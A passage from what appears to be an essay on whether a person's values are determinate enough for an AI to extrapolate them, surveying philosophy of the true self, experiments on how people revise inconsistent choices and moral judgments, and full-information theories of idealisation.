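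There is also no reason to expect that a mechanism for controlling action evolved to find out what people ought to value. Heylighen (2026) describes instinctive values in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* as stand-ins for natural selection. An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids poison before it can kill them. He also notes that a person's criteria often conflict and can't be weighed precisely. Fred can enjoy bitter coffee without making a mistake, even if disliking bitterness helped his ancestors survive. For the same reason, his brain's way of settling conflicts could help keep him alive without having any particular authority over his values.

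### Which part counts as the person

Philosophers have tried to explain when a desire is a person's own in a sense that matters for self-government. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), describes an addict who craves a drug but wants to be moved by his desire to quit instead. Frankfurt calls this kind of want a second-order volition, and thinks it explains why the addict can regard the craving as a force outside himself. On this account, Fred's meta-preferences would determine what he values, as they did when he disowned his hatred of Steve.

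Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are only more desires. If Fred wants to crave ham and also wants not to want this, going up another level doesn't explain why the highest desire should win. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a desire, but then the decision seems to determine which desire wins. Watson proposed that people have values as well as desires. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet without thinking there is anything good about it. This correctly separates the urge from the player's values, but it assumes that he already has a way of judging what is good, which Fred lacks when he hesitates over the ham.

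Michael Bratman gives a larger role to plans in his essays in *Structures of Agency* (2007). A self-governing policy is a commitment about which desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. Fred might have a policy of giving no weight to a wish for revenge, even when the wish is strong. Such policies count as his because they connect his decisions over time and because he has no other policy that conflicts with them. This account comes closest to the kind of procedure an extrapolation needs, since a policy is stable, applies to new cases, and lets Fred recognize a lapse.

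But people have policies only about some things. Bratman also thinks that a person's value judgments often leave several options open, and that a policy can settle the choice. If Fred hasn't yet settled how much family tradition should count against the treatment of animals, there may not yet be a fact for his future policy to reflect.

Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that there is no finished self behind a person's choices. She compares a person to a city with a constitution, whose citizens may disagree but which acts when they follow its procedures. In the same way, Fred becomes one agent by acting on principles he can regard as his own. She rejects the view that reason and passion are two forces that fight until the stronger wins. Her account shows how a mind with many parts can have a single procedure, but constitutions can be vague, and people amend them. If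 Fred is still making himself into someone who would refuse the ham, or someone who would eat it, we can't extrapolate his values just by consulting a completed version of him.

In *The Mind is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater is more sceptical. He argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and motives and that the brain improvises thoughts as it needs them, which would explain why people readily defend choices they didn't make. In his view, each new thought builds on earlier ones, much as judges rely on precedents. This would explain why people's broad values stay fairly stable, since those who have often acted generously have many generous precedents to follow.

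Something about Fred could still determine how he would reflect. A jazz musician improvises, but years of practice have given her a style, and some notes would never occur to her. Chater's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that the result of Fred's reflection already exists inside him. If he reasons from precedents, a new question may resemble several of them, and the one he remembers first could guide his answer to that question and every later one.

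A further problem is that outsiders who try to identify the part that is really Fred may rely on their own values. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that people were more likely to attribute changes to someone's true self if they considered the changes morally good rather than bad. For changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently, participants' own politics affected where they found the true self. In another study, participants considered a man whose beliefs and feelings about homosexuality conflicted. They tended to see whichever side fitted their own values as his true self, rather than consistently choosing his beliefs or his feelings.

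This should make us less confident about the easy cases. Most readers agree that Fred's wish to be free of hatred reflects who he really is and that his hatred of Steve doesn't, but most also disapprove of killing Steve. If Fred hated the killing and his deepest wish was to become a man who could do it without regret, his desires would have the same structure, but readers would be much less persuaded that this wish reflected the real Fred. The experiments don't rule out a true self, but they do show that people's sense of having found one in somebody else is weak evidence. The designers of an extrapolation would probably share this bias.

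### A model with two sets of preferences

Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) gives a simple case for testing these ideas. He imagines an agent with two parts, a master and a slave. The master stands for the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act directly, but it can reward the slave with pleasure, punish it with pain, and rewrite some of its goals. The slave stands for the conscious mind. It controls what the agent does and says, and doesn't know that the master exists.

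Suppose Fred works this way. At 30, he is a number theorist who loves mathematics for its own sake, because the master has judged that mathematics will bring him status. At 40, he suddenly finds mathematics pointless and goes into politics and philanthropy. He sincerely denies that he wants power. If he gets it, his altruism may disappear, because the master no longer needs it.

Dai asks whose preferences an extrapolation should use, and considers three answers. If it treats the agent as a whole, the slave's goals look like means to the master's, so Fred really wants health, sex, status and power. If it uses only the slave's preferences, perhaps because only the slave is conscious, it gets mathematics if it extrapolates from Fred at 30 and philanthropy if it extrapolates from him at 40. This dependence on timing seems wrong to Dai. The extrapolation could also look for a compromise, but then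 someone has to decide how much status is worth how much mathematics, and neither the master's preferences nor the slave's determine that.

Commenters disagreed about whether the timing matters. One pointed out that people keep wanting what they came to want by chance, as with romantic love. Fred may have met his wife because he missed a train, but thinking about this doesn't make him love her less. Another asked what would happen if someone told the slave about the master and asked the slave what should be done. Dai replied that he didn't know and was asking the same question.

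Under extrapolation, the slave would first learn where its goals came from, because that is part of "knew more". Fred might then feel manipulated and give up mathematics. He might decide that he loves it anyway, as he loves his wife. Or he might sympathise with the master and offer it a share of his life. The model specifies the goals of both parts exactly, but it doesn't include a way for the slave to evaluate goals in light of their origin. So even complete knowledge of an agent's desires can leave its extrapolated values undetermined if the agent has no procedure for revising those desires.

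The model is crude as psychology. Dai calls it a toy model and says that it leaves out weakness of will. A commenter objected that a master seeking sex and status would be unlikely to choose mathematics, and that such interests are more plausibly by-products of a general tendency to focus on whatever a society encourages. Real people also aren't divided into two parts with separate lists of goals. But adding more parts that can change each other's goals wouldn't by itself supply the missing procedure.

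### Hidden rule or incomplete rule

A mixture of processes can still be a determinate procedure. Fred could follow a complicated but fixed rule that gives disgust a lot of weight in questions about food and almost none in questions about justice, and that gives weight to his friends' opinions about politics but not about his mother. Someone who watched him for a year might see only confusion, but more observation or a better theory of the brain could reveal the rule.

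He could also have an incomplete rule, which would produce similar confusion. If his rule is hidden, his corrections should converge as he learns more about what is influencing him, because he can remove the effects of stress or of who is in the room. If it is incomplete, he could understand all the influences and still correct himself differently on different occasions. Most of the experiments described here can't distinguish these cases, since they record a first judgment or a response to an interviewer a few minutes later.

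The evidence so far seems to me to favour an incomplete rule, though not decisively.

The arbitration rules neuroscientists have proposed select actions but take for granted what counts as a reward. The philosophical accounts describe ways of settling what to value, but the most convincing of them depend on policies and principles that people have adopted for only part of their lives. Where Fred has such a policy, or where all six processes reach the same answer, there can be a definite answer that nobody has yet worked out.

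Extrapolation would mostly concern unfamiliar questions. *Why we need a theory of human values*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that in extreme and unprecedented situations, people's choices, their stated preferences and what they would later regret could all conflict. Fred has had years of experience with food and family in which his feelings and forecasts could adjust to each other, but he has had none with designing a successor AI.

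The ham is an easier case, but it may still have no answer before Fred decides. If he has a policy that family comes first on such occasions, he has a reason to eat it, and refusing would be a lapse. If he has never settled the matter, neither choice would be a mistake, and what he does this Christmas may set a precedent for the next.

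## What people do when asked to reflect

Extrapolation predicts how a person would revise their values, so it helps to know how people revise them when given the chance. If Fred has a hidden rule, he should recognise his lapses and correct them in the same direction each time. Economists have tested this most carefully with gambles, because the axioms of decision theory are precise enough for an experimenter to show a person exactly how two of their choices conflict.

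### Savage's correction

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put some awkward choices to the statistician Leonard Savage, who was developing a theory of rational choice. In a well-known version, Fred draws one of 100 tickets. He chooses between A and B, and then separately between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
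| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, but D over C. Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this combination. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. If we ignore that column, the two choices are identical. In terms of expected utility, where $u$ is how much Fred values a sum in millions, preferring A to B requires

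$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and preferring D to C requires the opposite.

Savage violated his own sure-thing principle when Allais first asked him to choose between gambles. After thinking about it, he changed his choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there was no error, because it can be reasonable to accept lower expected winnings in exchange for certainty.

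In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people imaginary choices of this kind. Those who broke the principle read an argument for it, those who followed it read an argument against it, and then everyone chose again. Breaking it was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, but most of them followed the principle in the Allais problem. An AI predicting Fred's reflection would therefore have to decide whether to go by his verdict on the arguments or by the choices he makes after reading them.

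A sample of 29 people with nothing at stake is weak evidence, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments with real payments support the result. Participants in those experiments often kept their choices even after reading statements that challenged them.

### Becoming consistent, and agreeing with yourself later

Reading somebody else's argument is different from noticing a conflict in your own choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They described the same gambles in several ways, for example as two chance events in a row or by the overall probabilities alone. The software then showed students pairs of their own choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two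 situations. Students could change one choice, both or neither. About half of the pairs were placebos, in which the two choices already agreed. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the experiment.

These 237 students made conflicting choices consistent 46% of the time but changed only 1.9% of the placebos, so they weren't changing answers just because they were asked to reconsider. When their preferences ran in a circle, they agreed to rank the options 73% of the time. Over the two sessions, conflicts fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%, even though more than half of the students had said before making any choices that they could imagine having them.

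Students kept breaking one axiom, which requires people to ignore what they could have had instead. Suppose Fred gives up a guaranteed pension for a riskier plan and later chooses between two funds. The axiom says he should pick the fund he would have picked if nobody had offered him the pension. Students broke it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues accept that some of these students may really have cared about the option they gave up. However, it had no consistent effect on them, making their choices more cautious about as often as it made them bolder.

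When students left a conflict alone, 57% of the reasons they chose were that the situations were different enough to justify different choices, and 25% were that some of the options were equally good. When they revised, 46% of the reasons were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both reasons for revising as endorsing the axiom, because in both cases thinking seems to have brought the student closer to their real preference. But a student who made a mistake already had a preference and failed to act on it, while one whose wants changed may have discovered a preference or formed a new one, and probably couldn't say which.

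The repeat session provides some evidence about whether students were discovering preferences they already had. If they were, their revised choices should match across the two sessions. Before revision, 68.1% of choices matched, and after revision 72.2% did. Most students saw different sums of money the second time, which could have changed their choices for good reasons. But even among those who saw the same sums, the match only rose from 72.5% to 77.7%.

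Benjamin and colleagues conclude that students were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions, which were a few weeks apart. The overall increase in agreement between sessions is too large to attribute to chance, but it is small compared with the fall in conflicts within a session. Some of the remaining differences could be choices between options the students liked equally. Others are what we would expect if the axioms rule out a conflict without determining how to resolve it. If Fred prefers cake to salad, salad to soup and soup to cake, he can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal gives him a different favourite.

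### Which rules people want to follow

Students might also repair conflicts because they think the experimenter wants consistency. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore began by asking people which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. They could let the rule determine their choice or choose for themselves, and real money depended on the result. Six of the rules were standard axioms, and six were deliberately silly opposites. Under one of these, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%.

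They then chose between gambles in 33 problems, many of which earlier researchers had used to make people break the axioms. Wanting to follow a rule didn't help: people who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it, with an explanation of the conflict. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Their responses depended heavily on the rule:

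| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way whenever the same two gambles come up | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If A is best of A, B and C, choose A over B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Don't switch when an outcome that both gambles share is replaced by another | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
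| Independence | Don't switch when both gambles are mixed with the same third gamble | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Choose the gamble with the better chances of winning more | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Silly opposites | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, participants did both or made changes that still broke the rule. The percentages are shares of violations rather than of people, so participants with more violations count for more.

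Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. When participants resolved a conflict with an axiom, they usually changed their choices, as Savage did. But in more than a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it, even with the conflict explained on screen. Fatigue probably accounts for some of this. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for each axiom and 65% at their last.

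People sometimes changed their choices to obey even the silly rules, which had nothing to recommend them. This matters more in the follow-up, in which 500 people completed a short online version about independence, the axiom closest to Savage's principle. When their choices broke the axiom, they changed the choices 31% of the time, dropped the axiom 24% of the time and kept both 40% of the time. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31%, 22% and 41%. Fewer people accepted the opposite rule, but those who did were just as willing to change their choices for it. So when someone revises a choice to fit a rule, that isn't necessarily evidence that they have seen the point of the rule.

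The online participants also took a test of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, such as the one about the price of a bat and a ball. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores dropped it about as often as they changed their choices (30% against 27%). This counts against assuming that an idealised Fred would accept the axiom just because he thinks more carefully, though it doesn't show that careful thinkers reject it.

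### Repeating the experiment

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and ran a new, preregistered one with 451 people, focused on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms, but found evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that the other axioms may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If so, better understanding might produce more revisions or more rejections, and the data don't show which.

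Herweg and colleagues changed the experiment in ways that made it easier to see why someone might want to break a rule. They removed the silly rules, which might have made the real axioms look better by comparison. They also let people reconsider all their choices, including those that didn't break anything, and chose problems in which following an axiom could lead to regret. In one of these problems, the computer drew a number that put the participant in one of four situations:

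| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so dominance requires choosing the first. But someone who chooses the first and lands in the last column gets nothing, and knows that the second would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret has a reason to choose the second.

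Under these conditions, the results were almost the reverse of Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Between about 40% and just over 80% of participants accepted each axiom at first. Where behaviour had a clear interpretation, about 70% of violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Herweg and colleagues could classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one intentionally.

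The two studies also count outcomes differently. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up both following the rule and endorsing it, and intentional if they end up doing neither. Someone who keeps endorsing a rule while breaking it falls into neither group, so the 70% covers only people who resolved the conflict. The earlier experiment counted these cases as unresolved conflicts, and they made up more than a third of the total.

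Reflection seems to increase people's support for an axiom when they consider it as an abstract rule, and to reduce their support when they can see what they might lose by obeying it. Both presentations give people true and relevant information. An extrapolation would have to show Fred both, and nobody has established which would influence him more after he had seen them together.

### Moral arguments and time to think

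Gambles are a favourable case for consistency, since few people have deep feelings about them and the rules are exact. People care more about moral questions and have less to check their answers against. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave some participants the same kind of misleading puzzle before a set of moral dilemmas, to encourage reflection, and gave it to others afterwards. Those who did the puzzles first were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several, especially if they had done well on the puzzles.

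Their second experiment used the story of Julie and Mark, the brother and sister whose harmless incest people condemn in the dumbfounding studies. Each participant read either a strong or a weak argument that the couple had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, and that this was no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. The weak one was, roughly, that their lovemaking added to the amount of love in the world. The two arguments had similar effects on participants who answered immediately, but the strong one was more persuasive among those who had to wait two minutes before answering.

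We would hope to find this if reflection responds to reasons. However, it takes a large sample to establish an effect that appears only with one combination of argument and delay, so this experiment should carry limited weight until larger ones confirm the result. It also tested arguments on only one side. Someone who spent the two minutes reading a good defence of the taboo might have moved the other way.

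### Philosophers and the order of cases

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which people judged moral cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. If practice at moral reasoning makes judgments more stable, professional philosophers should show it most clearly. The study compared 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of similar cases, including versions of the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, in different orders. People who judged the footbridge case first were more likely to give both cases the same rating.

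The order of the cases also affected the principles that philosophers endorsed afterwards. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same death as a means. Philosophers know this doctrine well, but whether they accepted it depended partly on which case they had seen first a few minutes earlier. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because if Fred builds a principle on judgments that depend on order, the principle can preserve the effect of that order long after he has forgotten which case came first.

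In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers answering an online questionnaire would do better if they took more time and thought harder. They made some participants wait before answering, and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effect of order, or the effect of wording in a problem about a disease, where people choose differently if the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or said they already had a stable opinion on it, were affected just as much.

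Nobody in these experiments saw both orders and then had the chance to reconsider. A philosopher who learned that she accepted double effect only because the footbridge case came second might withdraw her answer, or she might conclude that this order was better because it let her see the side-effect case without a more horrible one in mind. The experiments show that expertise and a short delay don't remove the influence of order, but not what people would do once they knew about it.

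### A class on eating meat

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a better test of Fred's situation with the ham. The researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students in the meat group read an article defending vegetarianism, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. In a later questionnaire, 43% of them agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

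The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. So the class seems to have changed what students did as well as what they said, which few laboratory studies can show.

The same team reported similar changes in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). In three more classes, with 730 students, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after it. Among 113 students with usable receipts, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, while it stayed constant among 226 students who hadn't had the lesson. Half of the students in the three classes also watched a film with footage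 of factory farms, but it made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that shocking images caused most of the change. However, the researchers didn't assign students to the meat lesson at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

These results suggest that many people's views about meat aren't settled, since an hour or two of argument changes some of them. The results don't show where those views would settle. The students discussed the topic but read an article for only one side, and most of them kept buying meat about as often as before. Fred could give up ham after the class, then start eating it again after a course on the value of family traditions.

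### Helping patients clarify their values

Doctors have a practical reason to help patients work out what they value. A man with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, which could leave him impotent, and monitoring, which leaves the cancer in place. The right choice depends on how he weighs these risks. Many hospitals offer booklets or websites called decision aids, and some of these aids include exercises to help patients clarify their values. A patient might rate how much each outcome matters, list reasons for and against each option, or trade one risk against another until the options seem equally good.

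In *Clarifying Values*, Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues (2013) reviewed trials of these exercises and found that some made decisions easier or better matched to what patients said they wanted, while others made no clear difference. In an updated review of more trials, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) found that the exercises reduced the share of patients whose choice conflicted with their stated values by about four percentage points. Patients also felt less torn about the decision. Methods that calculate which option best fits the patient's ratings did best at matching choices to values.

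That is useful for a hospital, but it is weaker evidence of determinacy than it seems. Researchers usually judge whether a choice fits a patient's values by comparing it with what the patient says matters. If the patient chose the option with the highest score, the choice would match the ratings very well even if the patient had made them up during the exercise. A method that does the sums for the patient therefore has an advantage on this measure. To test whether patients were discovering values they already had, researchers would need to repeat the exercise with a different method and see whether it produced the same weights.

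Feeling less torn has a similar limitation, because the relief could come from finding the answer or just from settling on one. Either may benefit a patient who has to decide by Friday.

### Reflection guided by a language model

Language models can now conduct this sort of exercise with anyone. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman used GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to difficult questions, including one from a girl considering an abortion. Participants described what they thought was important in such a situation, and GPT-4 wrote a short summary of the value behind their answers. Participants later judged whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser. About 89% felt the process had represented them well.

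This is encouraging about the experience, but in the choice-blindness experiments people also readily accepted and explained answers they hadn't given. A well-written summary could feel like a discovery even if another model would have written a different one. Researchers could test this by having several models interview each person separately and checking whether the summaries agree.

There is evidence that guidance from a model can push people in arbitrary directions. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked an early version of ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans before asking about a trolley or footbridge case. Participants' judgments moved towards the advice,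 even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it.

Larger experiments on political persuasion show how much the choice of model and instructions can matter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Extra persuasion training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. The same changes tended to make the models less accurate. These models were trying to persuade people rather than help them reflect, so the figures may overstate how much a neutral guide would influence people. But even a neutral guide has to decide which consideration to mention next, so the conclusion someone reaches with a model may partly reflect the choices of whoever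 wrote its instructions.

### How much would carry over to an idealised Fred

These people all thought for minutes, or at most weeks, with ordinary memories and limited patience. Some of what they did would probably disappear under idealisation. An idealised Fred wouldn't leave a conflict unresolved because he was tired, or break a rule because he had misread a probability. He would understand dominance and independence as well as any economist. Participants would then resolve many of the conflicts they had left alone.

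A more confident and better informed Fred might also be less obedient and keep more of his violations, as did the students who cared about a sure thing they had turned down. Participants in these experiments could suspect that someone wanted them to be consistent, and some changed their choices to follow rules they had no reason to like. People corrected 47% of their violations, but idealisation could lower that share as well as raise it.

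Order effects are harder to judge. An idealised Fred could remember every case and consider them all together, which would remove any influence that depends on forgetting. He could also learn what he would have concluded if he had met the cases in another order. But if he cared about the footbridge in one order and not in the other, knowing this wouldn't tell him which response to trust. The philosophers did not improve after a short delay, which makes it less likely that more time alone would settle the matter, though that delay was far shorter than the years of thought an extrapolation would allow.

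The finding most likely to carry over is that there is more than one way to make preferences consistent, because this depends on what the axioms require rather than on any weakness in the people who try to follow them. Suppose Fred prefers cake to salad, salad to soup, and soup to cake. Greater intelligence helps him see the circle, but he needs some other reason to give up one preference rather than another. Sometimes he will have one, such as remembering that he has never really enjoyed soup. When he doesn't, he can become consistent by giving up any of the three, and his lunch will depend on which one he gives up.

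## Choosing the idealisation

When nothing about Fred favours one way of making his preferences consistent, somebody has to choose a procedure for the AI to use. A popular proposal among philosophers is to ask what a person would want if they had all the facts. Most of these philosophers were trying to explain what makes a life good for the person living it, rather than how an AI should act, and they wanted to do so without assuming that anything is good for people apart from what they want.

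### Full information

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this approach to John Stuart Mill, who let people fully acquainted with two options decide which is better. Henry Sidgwick later suggested that the desirable is what someone would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like.

Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and called it cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at suitable moments, and any desire that survives is rational. If Fred has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child, Brandt would have him dwell on how rarely dogs bite. His aversion is irrational if it fades and rational if it stays, even if it looks odd to others. Brandt wanted to avoid value judgments, so the therapy supplies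 only facts and logic.

In his 1986 version, Peter Railton treats the fully informed person as an advisor and asks what they would want their ordinary, uninformed self to want. This can differ from what the advisor wants for themselves, because the two are in different situations. A fully informed Fred has no use for a map, but he would want the lost Fred to buy one. Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want water.

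Full-information theories appeal partly because they make a person's good depend on something in the person, as Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. Otherwise, the person could reasonably ask why they should care about it. Full information also appeals to anyone designing an extrapolation, because it seems to leave the designer nothing to decide. Nobody could accuse an AI that gives Fred every fact of picking the facts that suit it.

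David Velleman argued in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988) that the designer still has to decide how to present the facts. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. How much a fact changes what someone wants depends partly on how they represent it to themselves.
2. Most facts have many accurate and vivid representations.
3. The instruction to give someone all the facts doesn't select one of these.
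4. So there may be no single answer to what someone would want if they had all the facts.

Fred could learn about pig farming from a table of injuries, a film, or a farmer's account of her working day. All three could be true and vivid and still affect him differently. Wording affects philosophers' judgments, which supports the first premise, but presentation doesn't always matter, as the film in the classes on meat showed.

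Giving Fred every representation wouldn't solve the problem, because he would still have to think about the farm in some way when he decides, and he can't attend equally to the table, the film and the farmer. A better reply is that one representation is more accurate than the others. If the question is what some life would be like for Fred, the most accurate way to inform him is to let him live it.

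### Lives that don't fit into one mind

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubted that one mind could hold all this experience. Their arguments differ, but both support something like the following:

1. To rank Fred's possible lives, an advisor has to know what each would be like for him.
2. Descriptions leave some of this out, so for some lives the advisor needs to have had the experience.
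3. Some experiences are open only to someone who hasn't had certain others, or who has a particular character.
4. So no single advisor can know accurately what all of Fred's possible lives would be like.

Sobel illustrates the third premise with a first kiss. Fred could have had his first kiss with any of several people, but an advisor who has already lived through some of these kisses can't experience the next one as a first. The advisor could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. But the advisor would then remember hundreds of first kisses, and it is far from clear that any of them would still seem the way it did at the time.

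Rosati examines the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which people could survey all their possible lives. Suppose Fred could become a monk or a salesman. The monk loves a silence that the salesman would find unbearable. An advisor with the monk's temperament can't know from the inside what is good about selling, and an advisor with neither temperament knows both lives only as an outsider. The advisor's own character when he compares the two lives will also affect which one he prefers.

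According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati also starts from the premise that a person's good must connect with what they care about. Thousands of lifetimes of experience could break that connection by making the advisor a stranger to Fred. Sobel had a similar worry. Murphy (1999) quotes him as writing that the limits removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, Fred might treasure an old friendship partly because he will have time for so few such friendships.

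These arguments work well against a perfectly informed advisor, but an extrapolation could work with less than full information. To find out whether Fred would rather work as a baker or a gardener, an AI could let two copies of him try the jobs for a year and then talk to each other. Their reports would be imperfect, but Fred would know much more than he does now. However, someone would have to decide when he knows enough. If he prefers baking after a year of trying both and gardening after five, his preference depends on how long the trial lasts, and full information can't serve as the stopping point because nobody could reach it.

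### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's objection applies even if perfect information is possible. *Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) compares idealisation with maintaining a watch. People change the battery and clean the mechanism because the time is independent of the watch, and a well-maintained watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and people would not have this reason to maintain it.

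Someone who thinks there are independent truths about value can treat Fred like the watch and inform him so that he judges more accurately. Subjectivists about well-being can't, because they think Fred's desires make things good for him. Enoch argues that this leaves them with two bad options. They can use his actual desires, which fits their theory but implies that it is good for him to drink a glass of petrol he mistakes for gin. Or they can use his informed desires, which gives better answers, but then they seem to have chosen this procedure because they already knew which answers were better.

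Enoch also considers whether idealisation could be defended as a copy of ordinary practice, since people who are unsure whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it more fully. He answers that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are finding out about something independent of their response. He accepts that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise the ordinary understanding of value is in a better position. This concession matters because several well-known subjectivists, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

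Sobel's 2009 reply compares idealisation to testing which ice cream flavour someone likes best. Testers might vary the order, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and have them clean their palate between samples. They can do this without knowing or caring which flavour wins. They do rely on an independent fact, which is what each flavour is like to eat. Sobel thinks idealisation should likewise give a person an accurate impression of what each option would be like. If Fred wants to marry his high-school sweetheart and is wrong about what the marriage would be like, his desire is in a sense for a marriage that isn't one of his options.

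He also rejects the suggestion that subjectivists chose full information to get the answers they already wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a highly idealised person would want. If so, appealing to such a person would be a poor way to secure particular answers.

I think Sobel wins this part of the argument. His reason for informing Fred's desires doesn't depend on independent truths about value, and it covers the diamond, the petrol and the marriage. Enoch wasn't satisfied, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

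But the reply justifies less idealisation than an extrapolation needs. After a perfectly fair tasting, Fred's preferences between flavours may still be circular. He is no longer wrong about any flavour, so accuracy gives no reason to change him further. It also gives no reason to make him calmer, kinder or better at resisting temptation, unless his temper is distorting his view of the options. Philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders both overlook how different the roles of idealisation can be. Sobel's reply covers one role, correcting Fred's picture of an option, but not another, settling what he wants once that picture is accurate.

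The taster also stays the same in his examples. The testers should give Fred ice cream on a clean palate if that is how he will eat it, and serve curry first if he always has it after curry. The facts about the option determine how to run the test. But a life in politics would change the person who judges it. To find out whether Fred would like it, the testers would have to choose between the Fred who hasn't lived that life and the Fred who has been shaped by it, and the two may disagree about whether the life is good.

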